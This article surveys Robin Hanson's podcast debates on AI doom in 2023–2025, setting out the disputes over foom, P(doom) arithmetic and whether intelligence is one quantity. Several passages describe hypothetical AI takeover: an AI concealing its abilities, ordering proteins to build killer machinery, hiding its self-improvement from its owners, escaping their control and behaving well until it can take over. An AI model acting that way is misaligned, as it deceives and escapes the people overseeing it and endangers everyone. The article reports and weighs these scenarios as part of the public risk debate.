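# Robin Hanson's podcast debates on AI doom, 2023–2025

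## Who debated whom, and where

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that artificial intelligence is very unlikely to wipe out humanity in a sudden takeover. His main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks such a takeover is close to inevitable. Their dispute began on a blog they shared and resumed in 2023, mostly on podcasts, after ChatGPT had brought the subject to a large public. Hanson appeared on a political commentator's show, a cryptocurrency show and, in July 2024, a show devoted to debating AI and extinction. Yudkowsky did not join him on any of them, and Hanson spent most of the time answering Yudkowsky's arguments or debating someone else with similar views.

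### The people

The hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency show, introduced Hanson in April 2023 as a polymath and admitted that explaining what he does is "not a trivial task". Hanson described himself as conventional on methods and weird on topics. He looks for important questions to which nobody has yet applied the ordinary tools of economics and statistics. His biography on George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page lists AI risk among many other topics, including the "Great Filter" (the idea that some step between dead matter and a civilization spread across the stars must be extremely hard), a model of expansionist aliens, a theory of the sacred and, more recently, falling fertility and cultural drift.

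Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, has spent his career on AI risk. He founded LessWrong, the community blog where much of the early argument about the subject took place, and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from killing people.

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman host Bankless, which normally covers what they call internet money and internet finance. They came to the AI question as worried laymen, much like Richard Hanania, a political writer who hosts the CSPI podcast. By contrast, Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, describes his position as close to Yudkowsky's. In the notes to the episode *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, he says he is a member of PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

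### The 2008 debate

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued about how AI would improve once it came near human ability. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead of all others. Hanson expected progress to stay spread across many firms and many small advances, as it had with earlier technologies. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he had got involved in the subject alongside Yudkowsky, then his co-blogger. Zvi Mowshowitz, now a prolific writer on AI, says in Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* that the exchange brought him into the "rationalist" circle around LessWrong. The posts were later collected in an e-book, and Hanson wrote further essays arguing his side in 2009, 2011, 2013, 2019 and 2022.

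### Four terms

People in this dispute use a small private vocabulary, and some of the disagreement hides inside it.

*Foom*, a word that imitates the sound of something going up very fast, means a rapid and local rise of one AI system from modest ability to more power than the rest of the world combined. The usual proposed mechanism is self-improvement, in which a system good enough at designing AI designs a better version of itself, that version does the same, and the gains compound. In the 2022 Overcoming Bias post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson described a world of "familiar weak stupid slowly improving computers" in which a single uncontrolled AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly the range of mental work a person can) appears without warning and overwhelms every other power on Earth. If all AIs improved very fast together, that would not be a foom, because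 none would pull away from the others. Hanson's objection is largely to the idea that one of them would.

On Bankless, Yudkowsky defined *superintelligence* as something that can beat any human, and the whole of human civilization, at every cognitive task, according to the LessWrong *Full Transcript* of his episode. He compared it with Stockfish, a chess program whose moves you cannot improve on without consulting a stronger program. A superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity in everything, not only chess. He added that it would not be omniscient. It would not know your next move for certain, but it would have a good estimate of what you might do and a reply ready for each of your good options.

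Hanson uses "superintelligence" much more loosely than Yudkowsky does. "Any ordinary corporation is a superintelligence of sorts," he told Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, because a corporation can do far more than any one person and can also improve itself, though slowly. Hanania liked the idea and used Walmart as an example. Walmart only has to outdo a single human to qualify under Hanson's usage, but under Yudkowsky's it would have to outdo everybody, including every other corporation, and it is nowhere near doing that. Evidence that firms are safe to live with is therefore evidence about superintelligence in Hanson's sense, and applying it to Yudkowsky's sense requires further argument.

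*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what its makers, or humanity, want. Hanania had heard Yudkowsky illustrate the difficulty by saying that nobody knows how to give a machine the goal of copying a strawberry, molecule for molecule, without it destroying the world. Hanania asked why one couldn't just add "don't make us regret this" to the instructions, then realised that a machine could obey by killing everyone, since nobody would be left to regret anything. Hanson added that it could also rearrange people's brains so that they never felt regret again. He explained the worry fairly, though he doesn't share it. A human employee given an assignment works within many unspoken limits, partly because he is weak and surrounded by other people, and the fear is of a machine that has the assignment without those limits. Hanson doubted the assumption that there would be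 only one such machine.

*P(doom)* is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term has no fixed deadline and no agreed definition of doom, so two people can compare figures without realizing that they are estimating different things.

### Out of the conversation and back in

Hanson published *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on 23 June 2022. He opened by complaining that, although he had been part of the AI risk conversation as a sceptic when it was starting, it was now far larger and "it seems years since others in this convo engaged me on it". He conceded that he had read only a small fraction of what people had written since, and that he might well be missing something they all understood. He also thought that the field had far more resources for advocates than for sceptics. He ended by asking readers what he was missing, and why AI would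 advance in so much bigger jumps than earlier technologies that people should start trying to control it this early.

Hanson did get some replies, of a kind. One LessWrong commenter, under a linkpost to the essay, wrote that he didn't feel particularly motivated to engage with Hanson because Hanson was offering his own argument for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk. This is a fair point about procedure, but it also somewhat confirms Hanson's complaint. Each side thought the other should start by addressing its opponent's case.

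ChatGPT enlarged the audience for debates about AI risk. In *AI risk, again*, posted on 3 March, Hanson (2023) observed that language models had "spooked a great many" and that his Twitter feed was full of people calling it irresponsible to build and release them at all. He had returned to the subject, and within two weeks he discussed it on a podcast.

### The episode that frightened its hosts

Part of that spring's alarm came from Bankless. In February 2023 Adams and Hoffman had Yudkowsky on, expecting to discuss AI safety for a while and then turn to crypto. When asked early in the episode how dangerous ChatGPT itself was, Yudkowsky answered "Zero", because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He said he hoped the technology would stall there for ten years, but that he didn't predict it would.

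Yudkowsky laid out his prediction in steps. A research lab makes a big advance, perhaps because investors have given it ten times the money for chips, because someone invents a new algorithm, or because engineers finally get last year's algorithm to run well. The resulting AI crosses a critical threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, and its abilities then grow rapidly. It is smart enough not to reveal itself. It emails instructions to a commercial lab that makes DNA and proteins to order, and pays someone to mix the products together. The mixture produces microscopic machinery that builds things like bacteria out of diamond-like material, and these copy themselves using sunlight and elements in the air. A couple of days later, everybody on Earth falls over dead in the same second. He called this the scenario for a machine only as smart as he is, and a smarter one might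 think of something better.

The hosts never got back to their agenda. "Nothing else mattered," Adams said in the introduction he and Hoffman recorded afterwards. He warned listeners not to go on if they weren't ready for an existential crisis, and compared his gratitude for Yudkowsky's honesty to that of a patient whose doctor has just told him his illness is terminal. He wanted to refute the argument but said he didn't know enough to do it. Adams later told Hanson that both hosts had come away with an existential crisis, although in the introduction Hoffman had described himself as someone who hears such things and gets on with his life.

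The hosts invited Hanson on the show to rebut Yudkowsky's episode rather than to debate him. Adams told Hanson that Yudkowsky had been sure the end would come, but not whether it would take two years or twenty, and that the hosts "had to like find someone" who could give them another interpretation. Hanson hadn't listened to the episode, as Adams acknowledged on air, so he relied on what he already knew of Yudkowsky's position, which he had known well from the previous fifteen years.

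### The exchanges of 2023 and 2024

Hanania interviewed Hanson first. The Yudkowsky episode had unsettled Hanania too, and he was somewhat embarrassed to discover afterwards that Hanson had been disputing Yudkowsky's claims for about 15 years. He invited both men on, but Yudkowsky didn't reply, so he interviewed Hanson alone and put the doomers' arguments to him as best he could. The interview, CSPI's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, came out on 13 March 2023 and runs for an hour and 42 minutes.

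Hanson also set out his views for general readers in an essay for the magazine Quillette, and Panickssery (2023), in *[linkpost] "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson*, posted extracts from it on 14 April. The show's own site dates Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023) to 15 April, while the public podcast feed dates it to 17 April and titles it *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. The episode is about as long as the CSPI interview, but only about an hour of it is on AI. The last part is mostly about aliens, with a couple of minutes on crypto at the end. Asked whether everyone is going to die, Hanson began by separating two fears. He granted that civilization, over a long enough time, may go to places that would scare people alive now. But he thought that to fear AI will kill everyone soon, one had to make many unlikely assumptions.

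Meanwhile, Hanson was inviting people to talk with him about AI risk, for reasons he gave in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, published on 11 May. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock had brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, and asked both groups about the risk of catastrophe. Hanson had heard a rumour that the exercise covered four dangers (AI, nuclear weapons, engineered disease and carbon dioxide) and that AI was the only one on which long discussion failed to close the gap between the groups. This fitted his own experience that the two sides talk past each other on AI, which he hoped to remedy with a series of conversations.

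Hanson's post lists fourteen debates, starting with his Bankless appearance, and says that "most" are recorded and posted. Sources other than Hanson confirm two of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, announced an hour-long YouTube conversation with Hanson in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*. He credited the idea to Hanson and described the aim as finding possibilities outside "the Yudkowskyan doom scenario", so this was more a joint exploration than a debate. The reading list in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* includes Hanson's conversation with Grace, who runs AI Impacts. She was an unusual partner for him because she had written a long list of counterarguments to the standard case for AI risk but was still worried about it.

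Hanson's list also includes Agnes Callard, a philosopher who co-hosts the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with him, and David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher. It also names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, Mowshowitz, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The list is the only evidence for the debates with those three, and Hanson's word "most" makes it unclear whether each recording was released. The table omits all three.

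The exchange that most resembles a formal debate came more than a year later. Shapira announced it as a two-hour "AI doom debate" that continued Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate in light of recent AI progress. The topics included economic growth, human evolution and whether AIs would obey the law. Shapira also released two related episodes of his own, Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (2024) on 5 July, three days before the debate, and Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024) four days after it.

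| Date | Show | With whom | Length | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | CSPI podcast | Richard Hanania | 1 h 42 min | Interview |
| 17 April 2023 | Bankless, episode 167 | Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman | 1 h 42 min | Rebuttal of Yudkowsky, who was absent |
| By 11 May 2023 | Hanson's own series | Katja Grace | Not stated | Conversation |
| May 2023 | YouTube, at Hanson's suggestion | Scott Aaronson | About 1 h | Conversation |
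| May 2023 | Minds Almost Meeting | Agnes Callard and David Duvenaud | Not stated | Conversation |
| 8 July 2024 | Doom Debates | Liron Shapira | 2 h | Debate |

Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* is a written version of the 2024 debate. It combines lightly edited transcripts of passages he selected with commentary. The commentary includes arguments he thought of only after the debate, so Hanson could not answer them at the time.

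After July 2024, Shapira also debated Hanania, and he pointed his listeners to the sessions each of them had already held with Hanson. No recorded exchange between Hanson and an opponent on AI doom has come to light from the rest of 2024 or from 2025, on a crypto show or anywhere else. Some may have taken place, though their absence from the record fits Hanson's shift in interest towards fertility and culture.

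### The stated odds

Shapira puts his own P(doom) "on the order of 50%" and Hanson's below 1%. He calls this gap of at least fiftyfold shocking, but the two figures are less comparable than they look.

When Hanson gave Hanania his 1% figure sixteen months earlier, it was his probability for one scenario, in which a fast takeoff by a single AI ends the world. In the same conversation, he predicted that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth and that the planet's future rulers are unlikely to resemble us much. He doesn't count this as doom. Anyone who does would have to put his P(doom) well above 1%, based on the same predictions.

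Shapira's figure of 50%, which makes survival as likely as not, is odd in a different way, because he was standing in for Yudkowsky. In Adams's retelling, Yudkowsky had said that AI would kill everyone and that "we didn't have a chance". Shapira shares Yudkowsky's view of how the danger works, but with much less confidence.

According to the press report that Hanson quoted, the median AI expert in the Karger and Tetlock study gave a 3.9% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The study defined a catastrophe as fewer than 5,000 humans surviving. Shapira attached neither a deadline nor a definition to his own estimate or Hanson's, so the comparison is rough, but Hanson's estimate is close to the median superforecaster's and Shapira's is more than ten times the median expert's.

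## Is AI doom a chain of unlikely steps?

Hanson's main argument against AI doom is that the story has too many parts. On Bankless he spent about seven minutes going through them.

### The story as Hanson tells it

An AI system starts out as one of many, and it isn't the most powerful or interesting. Its owners use it, test it and monitor it. Somebody gives it the task of improving itself. Hanson said that people have tried this and that it usually doesn't work very well. Engineers normally improve an AI system with more data, more hardware or a new algorithm.

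This time the system finds a method that makes it better at improving itself than all the other AI systems in the world combined. Most technical progress comes from many small improvements, but this is a single enormous one. It is also very broad, while most innovations help only with a narrow range of tasks. Hanson suggested that the method might go on working for ten orders of magnitude, a ten-billion-fold gain.

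Along the way, the system changes its own software, the resources it asks for, and how it spends its time and money. Its owners either don't notice these changes or interpret them hopefully. Eventually the system can hide what it is doing, or take control of itself and fight off anyone the owners call in to help. At some point it turns from a tool into an agent, meaning a system with its own goals and a plan for its own future, and those goals become radically different from the ones it started with. It grows more powerful than everything else in the world and destroys people, because they are now useful to it mainly for their atoms.

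Hanson used an AI taxi driver to explain what it means to say that such a system has goals. The routes it picks and how carefully it drives show how it weighs speed against safety, but not what goals it would have as a mountain climber, because it doesn't climb mountains.

Hanson had published a shorter version six weeks earlier in *AI risk, again*. He gave another in the 2024 debate, and Shapira wrote that version up as a list of seven assumptions. The versions overlap but aren't identical.

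| Assumption | *AI risk, again*, March 2023 | Bankless, April 2023 | Debate with Shapira, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system improves itself enormously | Yes, through a single innovation | Yes, and the method doesn't run out | Yes |
| The improvement is broad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owners or testers fail to catch it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It acts as an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It escapes its owners' control | Not a separate item | Yes | Yes |
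| Its goals end up far from its owners' | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals don't stop it | Yes, they can't get the innovation | Yes, it can resist them | Yes, other AIs don't notice or oppose it |
| It can manage its own huge internal organisation | Yes | Not in the story | No |
| It kills everyone | "Perhaps" | Yes | Not a separate item |

Nobody has settled how many assumptions the AI doom scenario requires. The number matters when someone multiplies the assumptions' probabilities, because each extra assumption lowers the estimated chance of doom. It would hardly matter if the list only explained the scenario.

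### The arithmetic

Shapira illustrated the argument by supposing that each of the seven assumptions has a 50% chance of being true and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that all seven are true is then 0.5 to the seventh power, or about 0.78%. That is consistent with Hanson's stated P(doom) of below 1%, but the 50% figures are Shapira's illustration. Hanson gave no figures for the separate steps on Bankless, in *AI risk, again*, or in the published highlights of the debate.

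If the assumptions aren't independent, the probability that they all hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second *given* the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The result can be very different from multiplying their separate probabilities.

| Chance that one system improves itself enormously | Chance of each of the other six, given those before it | Chance of all seven |
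|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.78% |
| 50% | 80% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 27% |
| 5% | 90% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% |

The top three rows have the same probability that the self-improvement happens. They differ only in how likely the later steps are if it does, and this raises the total from under 1% to more than a quarter. To reach Shapira's P(doom) of 50% this way, the seven steps' probabilities would have to average about 91%.

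The bottom two rows matter at least as much for judging Hanson. He doesn't need the steps to be independent if he thinks the enormous self-improvement is very improbable, and he seems to. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson accepted that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation. But he wrote that those were the three biggest innovations in history, and that each time a large part of the existing world grew together. He knew of no case in which one tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. Four days later he added a note about language models such as ChatGPT, which work by predicting the next piece of text. He argued that even if more data and hardware brought them to human level or beyond, this wouldn't be enough for a foom. To even attempt one, a model would have to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI system, and it might still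 fail.

### A known trick, and a fair demand

During the debate, Shapira called this style of argument a known trick and applied it to the opposite conclusion. He said that anyone who thinks foom won't happen has to believe that AI labs take great security precautions, that regulators can pause the work at the dangerous moments, and so on. With seven such conditions at 50% each, the chance of survival would also be 0.78%, but doom and survival can't both be that unlikely.

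The reversal is weaker than it looks, though. If all seven of Hanson's assumptions are necessary, the disaster is prevented if any one of them is false. Good security at the lab would be enough, even if regulators failed. Survival has many requirements only if the danger recurs, so that every lab has to be careful with every system. If 0.78% were the risk from a single advanced system, and a hundred systems each carried this risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 54%. Hanson's estimate is for the disaster happening at all, but his story follows one machine, so it is easy to confuse the two probabilities.

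Hanson had a good reply to Shapira. He said that if the seven assumptions only look like separate events, Shapira would have to name the underlying event that makes them all happen together. It isn't enough to observe that they *might* be correlated.

Shapira gave his best example only in his later commentary. Someone who accepts that a system improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with ours has already accepted most of what it takes to believe that people failed to monitor it and shut it down, even though that failure may sound doubtful on its own.

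This is correct, but it doesn't raise the total as much as it seems to. A system can only improve by many orders of magnitude if nobody stops it partway. If the probability of the improvement already accounts for the chance that somebody stops it, monitoring failure follows almost automatically, but that probability should be lower to begin with. If it leaves that chance out, the total still has to be multiplied by the probability that nobody stops the system.

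### One capable system as the common cause

The obvious answer to Hanson's demand is that one system becomes vastly more capable than everything else. A host on Bankless made a similar point to him in 2023, guessing that Yudkowsky would say Hanson's assumptions simply describe what intelligence does, with humans as the example. Whether any system is likely to get that far ahead is a separate dispute, and what follows assumes that one does.

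Broad ability then follows almost automatically, because a system that was spectacular at designing chips but hopeless at everything else wouldn't count as vastly more capable. Shapira thought most of Hanson's other requirements would follow in the same way. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, his reply to *AI risk, again*, Shapira (2023) argued that a superintelligence could build its own highly productive economy from scratch, whatever its competitors were doing, and that coordinating its own parts would be a small problem relative to its powers. He also thought a system that didn't appear to be an agent would need only a small modification to become one. Agency now looks like the easiest of the seven requirements to grant, since companies deliberately build and sell AI agents.

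A commenter on Shapira's post, apparently Hanson, argued that the system's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth, because it wasn't superintelligent at that stage. Another commenter replied that superintelligence wasn't necessary. In March 2023, the commenter wrote, developers had no good way to measure the qualities that might make a model dangerous, and no automatic switch to halt a training run at some threshold. Most of them didn't expect a sudden jump in ability, so they might not install such a switch even if they could. If a switch did trip, the engineers might test the model, find that it seemed fine and was better than anything on the market, and continue training.

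Someone objected that businesses track revenue closely and would quickly investigate if customers started leaving. The reply was that a hostile AI wouldn't behave badly enough to hurt revenue until it had already taken over. That seems right, and the case for expecting owners to miss the early signs is reasonable. But that case depends on the AI industry's habits in 2023 rather than on the AI's capability, so this step needs its own probability, which better monitoring would lower.

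Hanson himself supplied another link between the assumptions when he discussed speed, which isn't a separate item on his list. On Bankless he said that people assume fast improvement mainly because it makes the owners' ignorance believable, and that the system would have to improve faster than other AIs anyway to stand out from them. So if the improvement is very fast, two of the assumptions become more likely together. His own account therefore already includes some of the correlation he asked Shapira to demonstrate.

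Greater capability explains an AI's goals less well than it explains the other parts of the doom scenario. A much more capable system with the goals its owners intended would serve them much better. But Hanson's taxi driver example suggests how capability could cause trouble. The owners have only seen which goals the system pursues while driving. If it suddenly becomes able to do everything else, they will see which goals it pursues elsewhere, and they may dislike those goals even though they haven't changed. A host similarly said that an AI begins with no evolutionary history to give it human values. Hanson replied that companies model AIs on people, so that they can fill jobs people used to do, rather than picking them at random from all possible programs.

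A single very capable system would therefore explain the breadth, the escape from control and most of the rivals' failure to stop it, but not the owners' failure to notice the leap early on or the bad goals. If you put 50% on the leap in capability, 50% on the owners missing it and 50% on the goals being bad enough, and treat the rest as certain, the chance of doom is 12.5%. If you lower only the leap to 1%, the chance falls to 0.25%. Shapira is right that seven coin flips are the wrong model, but Hanson's conclusion that doom is unlikely still holds if he is right that the leap is very unlikely.

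### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't reason this way at all. LessWrong's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains why with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at most 50% at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. A 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have made it 25%.

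A low number in August might have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a lot of people. The more definite mistake was to assume that after winning four stages, Trump would still have only an even chance at the next. Silver knew what a conditional probability is, but people who only imagine being surprised four times don't revise their beliefs as far as they would if it actually happened. One of the stages also turned out to be optional, because Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight at the convention. And people dislike giving probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so asking them about enough stages can produce a tiny probability for almost anything. Yudkowsky calls the method "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it.

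Hanson's list has two of these faults. The chance that rivals fail to stop the system depends heavily on how powerful it has already become. The owners also don't need to be ignorant, since they could notice what is going on and carry on anyway because the product is good. The preference for middling probabilities is harder to attribute to Hanson, because his opponent supplied the 50% estimates.

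However, the fallacy is a poor reason to stop multiplying probabilities. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between a believer in doom and a naive questioner, makes the same accusation against the doomers. The believer says that two dozen things will change when AIs become stronger than people, and that humans can't get all of them right on the first critical try. The questioner asks whether this is the same fallacy. If each has an independent 95% chance of going right, the chance that all two dozen do is only about 29%. For the overall chance to be 90%, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. The same reasoning could "prove" that no computer will ever make pictures people like, because it would have to get the hands, birds, colours and composition right. The believer calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it.

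One reader replied that the formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and that the real mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to imagine properly that the earlier stages have happened. That seems the right lesson. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and claims that multiplying the stages of an AI takeover gives systematically low answers, even with conditional probabilities, though its author was only 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite danger, that listing enough separate routes to a disaster can make it look more likely than it is.

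### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), who is worried about AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he was at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divides the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
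| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% |

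The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five numbers by about 15%, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough to bring the product to just over 10%. Few people could say with confidence which of those two sets of numbers they believe. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* nevertheless asked reviewers for probabilities, explaining that even rough ones are preferable to words like "plausible". Rough probabilities at least show which premise people disagree about.

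Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that there was at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, but he considered that number "much too low". Others have dismissed the 5% as a case of the multiple-stage fallacy. The simplest version of this charge is wrong, because Carlsmith did condition each premise on the previous ones. He could still have failed to imagine vividly enough a world in which the first four premises had come true, and neither he nor anyone else can easily check.

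### What doom needs without foom

Carlsmith's premises don't mention a lone system, a secret breakthrough or a sudden jump. Neither does the central claim of *The Problem*, a statement of the case for doom from Soares and Yudkowsky's institute. It claims that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This claim is conditional, so getting a P(doom) from it requires multiplying by the chance that they build it that way. When Hanson's Quillette essay appeared on LessWrong as *What are reasonable AI fears*, a reader objected that people who report fear of AI in surveys often have slow scenarios in mind, without foom.

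Hanson has distinguished between the two fears. In an earlier post, *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now*, he treated rogue systems as a general problem and conceded that the prospect of a foom soon could give people more reason to work on it today. On Bankless he also agreed that if the improvement were slow and the owners still didn't notice, the scenario would play out the same way. Shapira wrote in his commentary that his case doesn't depend on a particular speed, and that even decades would be fast enough if people couldn't align the AIs or catch up with them.

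Without foom, several of Hanson's assumptions are unnecessary. No single system has to outrun all the others, and nobody has to stumble on an innovation of unprecedented size. The owners don't have to be oblivious either. They could keep handing more work to systems that perform well, even knowing that they don't fully understand those systems, because their competitors are doing the same.

An AI's goals could also be wrong from the start, without having to change. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of an AI whose only aim is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harmed everybody else. The argument depends on such a system seeking power, usually on the grounds that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*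 raises five challenges to the mathematical results meant to support this claim, so it shouldn't be taken for granted.

That leaves four conditions for doom: AIs as a group become able to overpower humanity, enough of them have goals that conflict badly with human survival, people fail to correct this in time, and nothing else, such as law or other AIs, protects humanity. Hanson's 1% estimate was for a foom, so we can't infer from it what probability he would give this version. He accepts part of it, since he expects artificial life to take over eventually, and on Bankless he said that some violence or theft is always possible. But he thinks that AIs will mostly displace people by peaceful and lawful competition.

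## Is intelligence one quantity that a single machine could have far more of?

Shapira named this question the first of two cruxes in the 2024 debate. He thinks intelligence is a single dimension that engineers can quickly raise far beyond the human level in one machine. Hanson thinks capability comes from a society accumulating and sharing innovations, so it has no single source to speed up. If Hanson is right, it's hard to see what would produce the enormous leap in the foom scenario.

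### Two accounts of capability

Shapira took the term *optimization power* from Yudkowsky. It means the ability to steer the world to a chosen outcome across many domains. He looks at its breadth (how many domains an AI can work in) and its depth (how well it does in each). Self-driving cars hadn't yet put many drivers out of work in 2024, but he counted them as an example of impressive depth because Waymo's cars could handle San Francisco and were, as far as he remembered, about ten times safer than a human driver.

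Shapira coined the term *goal-completeness*. An AI is goal-complete if it can accept any goal as input and then reach it. A chess program isn't, because it is designed only for chess. A system could accept any goal and still be weak, just as most people could take on the goal of ending malaria and make no progress. In Shapira's picture, systems improve by finding better plans for a given goal. He expects machines to play the real world as a strategy game, as Stockfish plays chess, very plausibly within three to ten years, or twenty to thirty if we are lucky.

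Hanson explains the same history with innovation, which he divides into invention, when somebody thinks of a thing, and diffusion, when other people take it up. He thinks diffusion usually matters more. In his view, culture let humans do this so much better than other animals. By culture he means the capacity to notice what others do, pick out what is worth copying, and copy it successfully. He told Shapira that optimization power leaves out the accumulation of one improvement on another.

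### Does culture rank below brains?

Shapira brought up a scheme from the 2008 debate that sorts the big events of history into three levels. The top level holds the dominant optimizers, which are natural selection, then human brains, then AGI. The second holds improvements to how those optimizers work, such as sex, writing and science, and the third holds particular inventions, such as the light bulb. Shapira put culture on the second level, next to writing.

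Hanson disagreed. He saw no reason to group culture with writing rather than with DNA evolution, and he said he would be suspicious of a history of optimization that left culture off the main list. He argued that humans have had their brains for half a million years, so brains can't be the recent event that needs explaining.

The ranking matters because it suggests what the next event might be. If only new kinds of brain belong at the top, a machine brain is the obvious successor. But if culture belongs there too, the largest gain in human power came without much change in the individual brain, and the next large gain may not require a better brain.

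In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper mostly about AI test scores, Krakauer (2026) takes a view of human history close to Hanson's. He credits the cognitive progress of the last 50,000 years to tools, symbols and institutions that people accumulated after their brains had stopped evolving substantially.

The timing is less decisive than it looks, though, because a constant factor can explain why growth sped up for humans and never for chimpanzees, even if it can't explain when. Shapira made roughly this point in his commentary after the debate. He agreed that human-level brains don't take off at once and first have to build supports such as culture, but he thinks better brains would give apes a better culture, while ape culture wouldn't advance without better brains.

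### What do apes lack?

Hanania had already tried the ape argument on Hanson in 2023, asking why, if humans improve vastly faster than chimpanzees, something smarter than humans wouldn't improve vastly faster still. Hanson replied that investors already put their money wherever improvement is cheapest, so an extra dollar spent where the smart people are earns about the same as a dollar spent anywhere else, and a fund that picked companies for their intelligence wouldn't beat the market. This answer is weak because any valuable input should earn equal returns at the margin once prices have adjusted to it, and equal returns are little evidence of what would happen if the supply of intelligence suddenly multiplied.

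Shapira got a more direct reply when he asked whether a present-day ape could become a scientist if it grew up in a virtual-reality headset, surrounded by a perfect simulation of an enlightened ape culture. Hanson said the headset wouldn't be enough, because apes lack the capacity to pick up a culture. He thought that if they'd had culture, they could have done science.

The two men agreed that ape and human brains differ in some way that matters enormously, but disagreed about what human brains are good at. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Hanson's definition of culture includes working out which things are relevant to copy. An animal that watches someone make a stone axe has to tell the strikes that shape the edge from the irrelevant scratching and chatter, and that takes some understanding of what the axe is for.

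In later commentary, Shapira suggests that "monkey see, monkey do" would already satisfy the definition, but this overlooks the part about relevance. He also doubts that an ape who copied human physicists really well could invent the theory of relativity. This objection is better, because someone has to have an idea before others can copy it.

### Brains that barely fit

Shapira's main evidence for a steep climb in intelligence was the size of the human head. Brains grew until birth became dangerous, because the mother's pelvis has to be wide enough for the baby's head but narrow enough for her to walk. To him, it looked as if natural selection had kept favoring bigger brains and only the pelvis had stopped their growth. This limit doesn't apply to AI. He added afterwards that humans have by far the highest encephalization quotient of any animal, a measure that compares brain size with the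 size expected for an animal's body mass.

Hanson agreed that bigger brains were valuable. A brain twice as large in each direction, and so eight times the volume, would certainly have more capacity, he said, though he didn't know how much more. But he didn't see enlarging the brain as one of the most promising ways to improve a human. He also thought that a brain a quarter the size of a human's might have supported culture equally well if it had the right features.

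Shapira then asked why the brain had kept growing if culture didn't need the extra size. Hanson offered the social brain hypothesis, a standard theory that our ancestors lived in a complicated social world and gained a lot from "more clever analysis" of it. He said bigger brains probably also helped people use culture. If much of the brain is there for clever analysis, Shapira asked in his commentary, why can't people also use it to design a better tool, and why isn't that the main reason for human success?

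Hanson's answer leaves room for something like general intelligence, but the theory he cited also weakens the argument from the pelvis. If bigger brains evolved for outwitting the neighbours, their benefit was partly relative. Heads could keep growing because being slightly cleverer than the next person was an advantage, without the group as a whole becoming much better at anything else. Selection pressing against a limit shows only that a slightly bigger brain did more good than harm at that size. Shapira's argument requires the gains to be steep and to continue well past that size.

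### The room above

Shapira also asked whether there was a lot of headroom above human intelligence, up to something like "a thousand IQ". Hanson said there was enormous headroom in capacity, and that our descendants would be vastly more capable than us in many ways. He objected only to dividing that capacity into IQ and other things.

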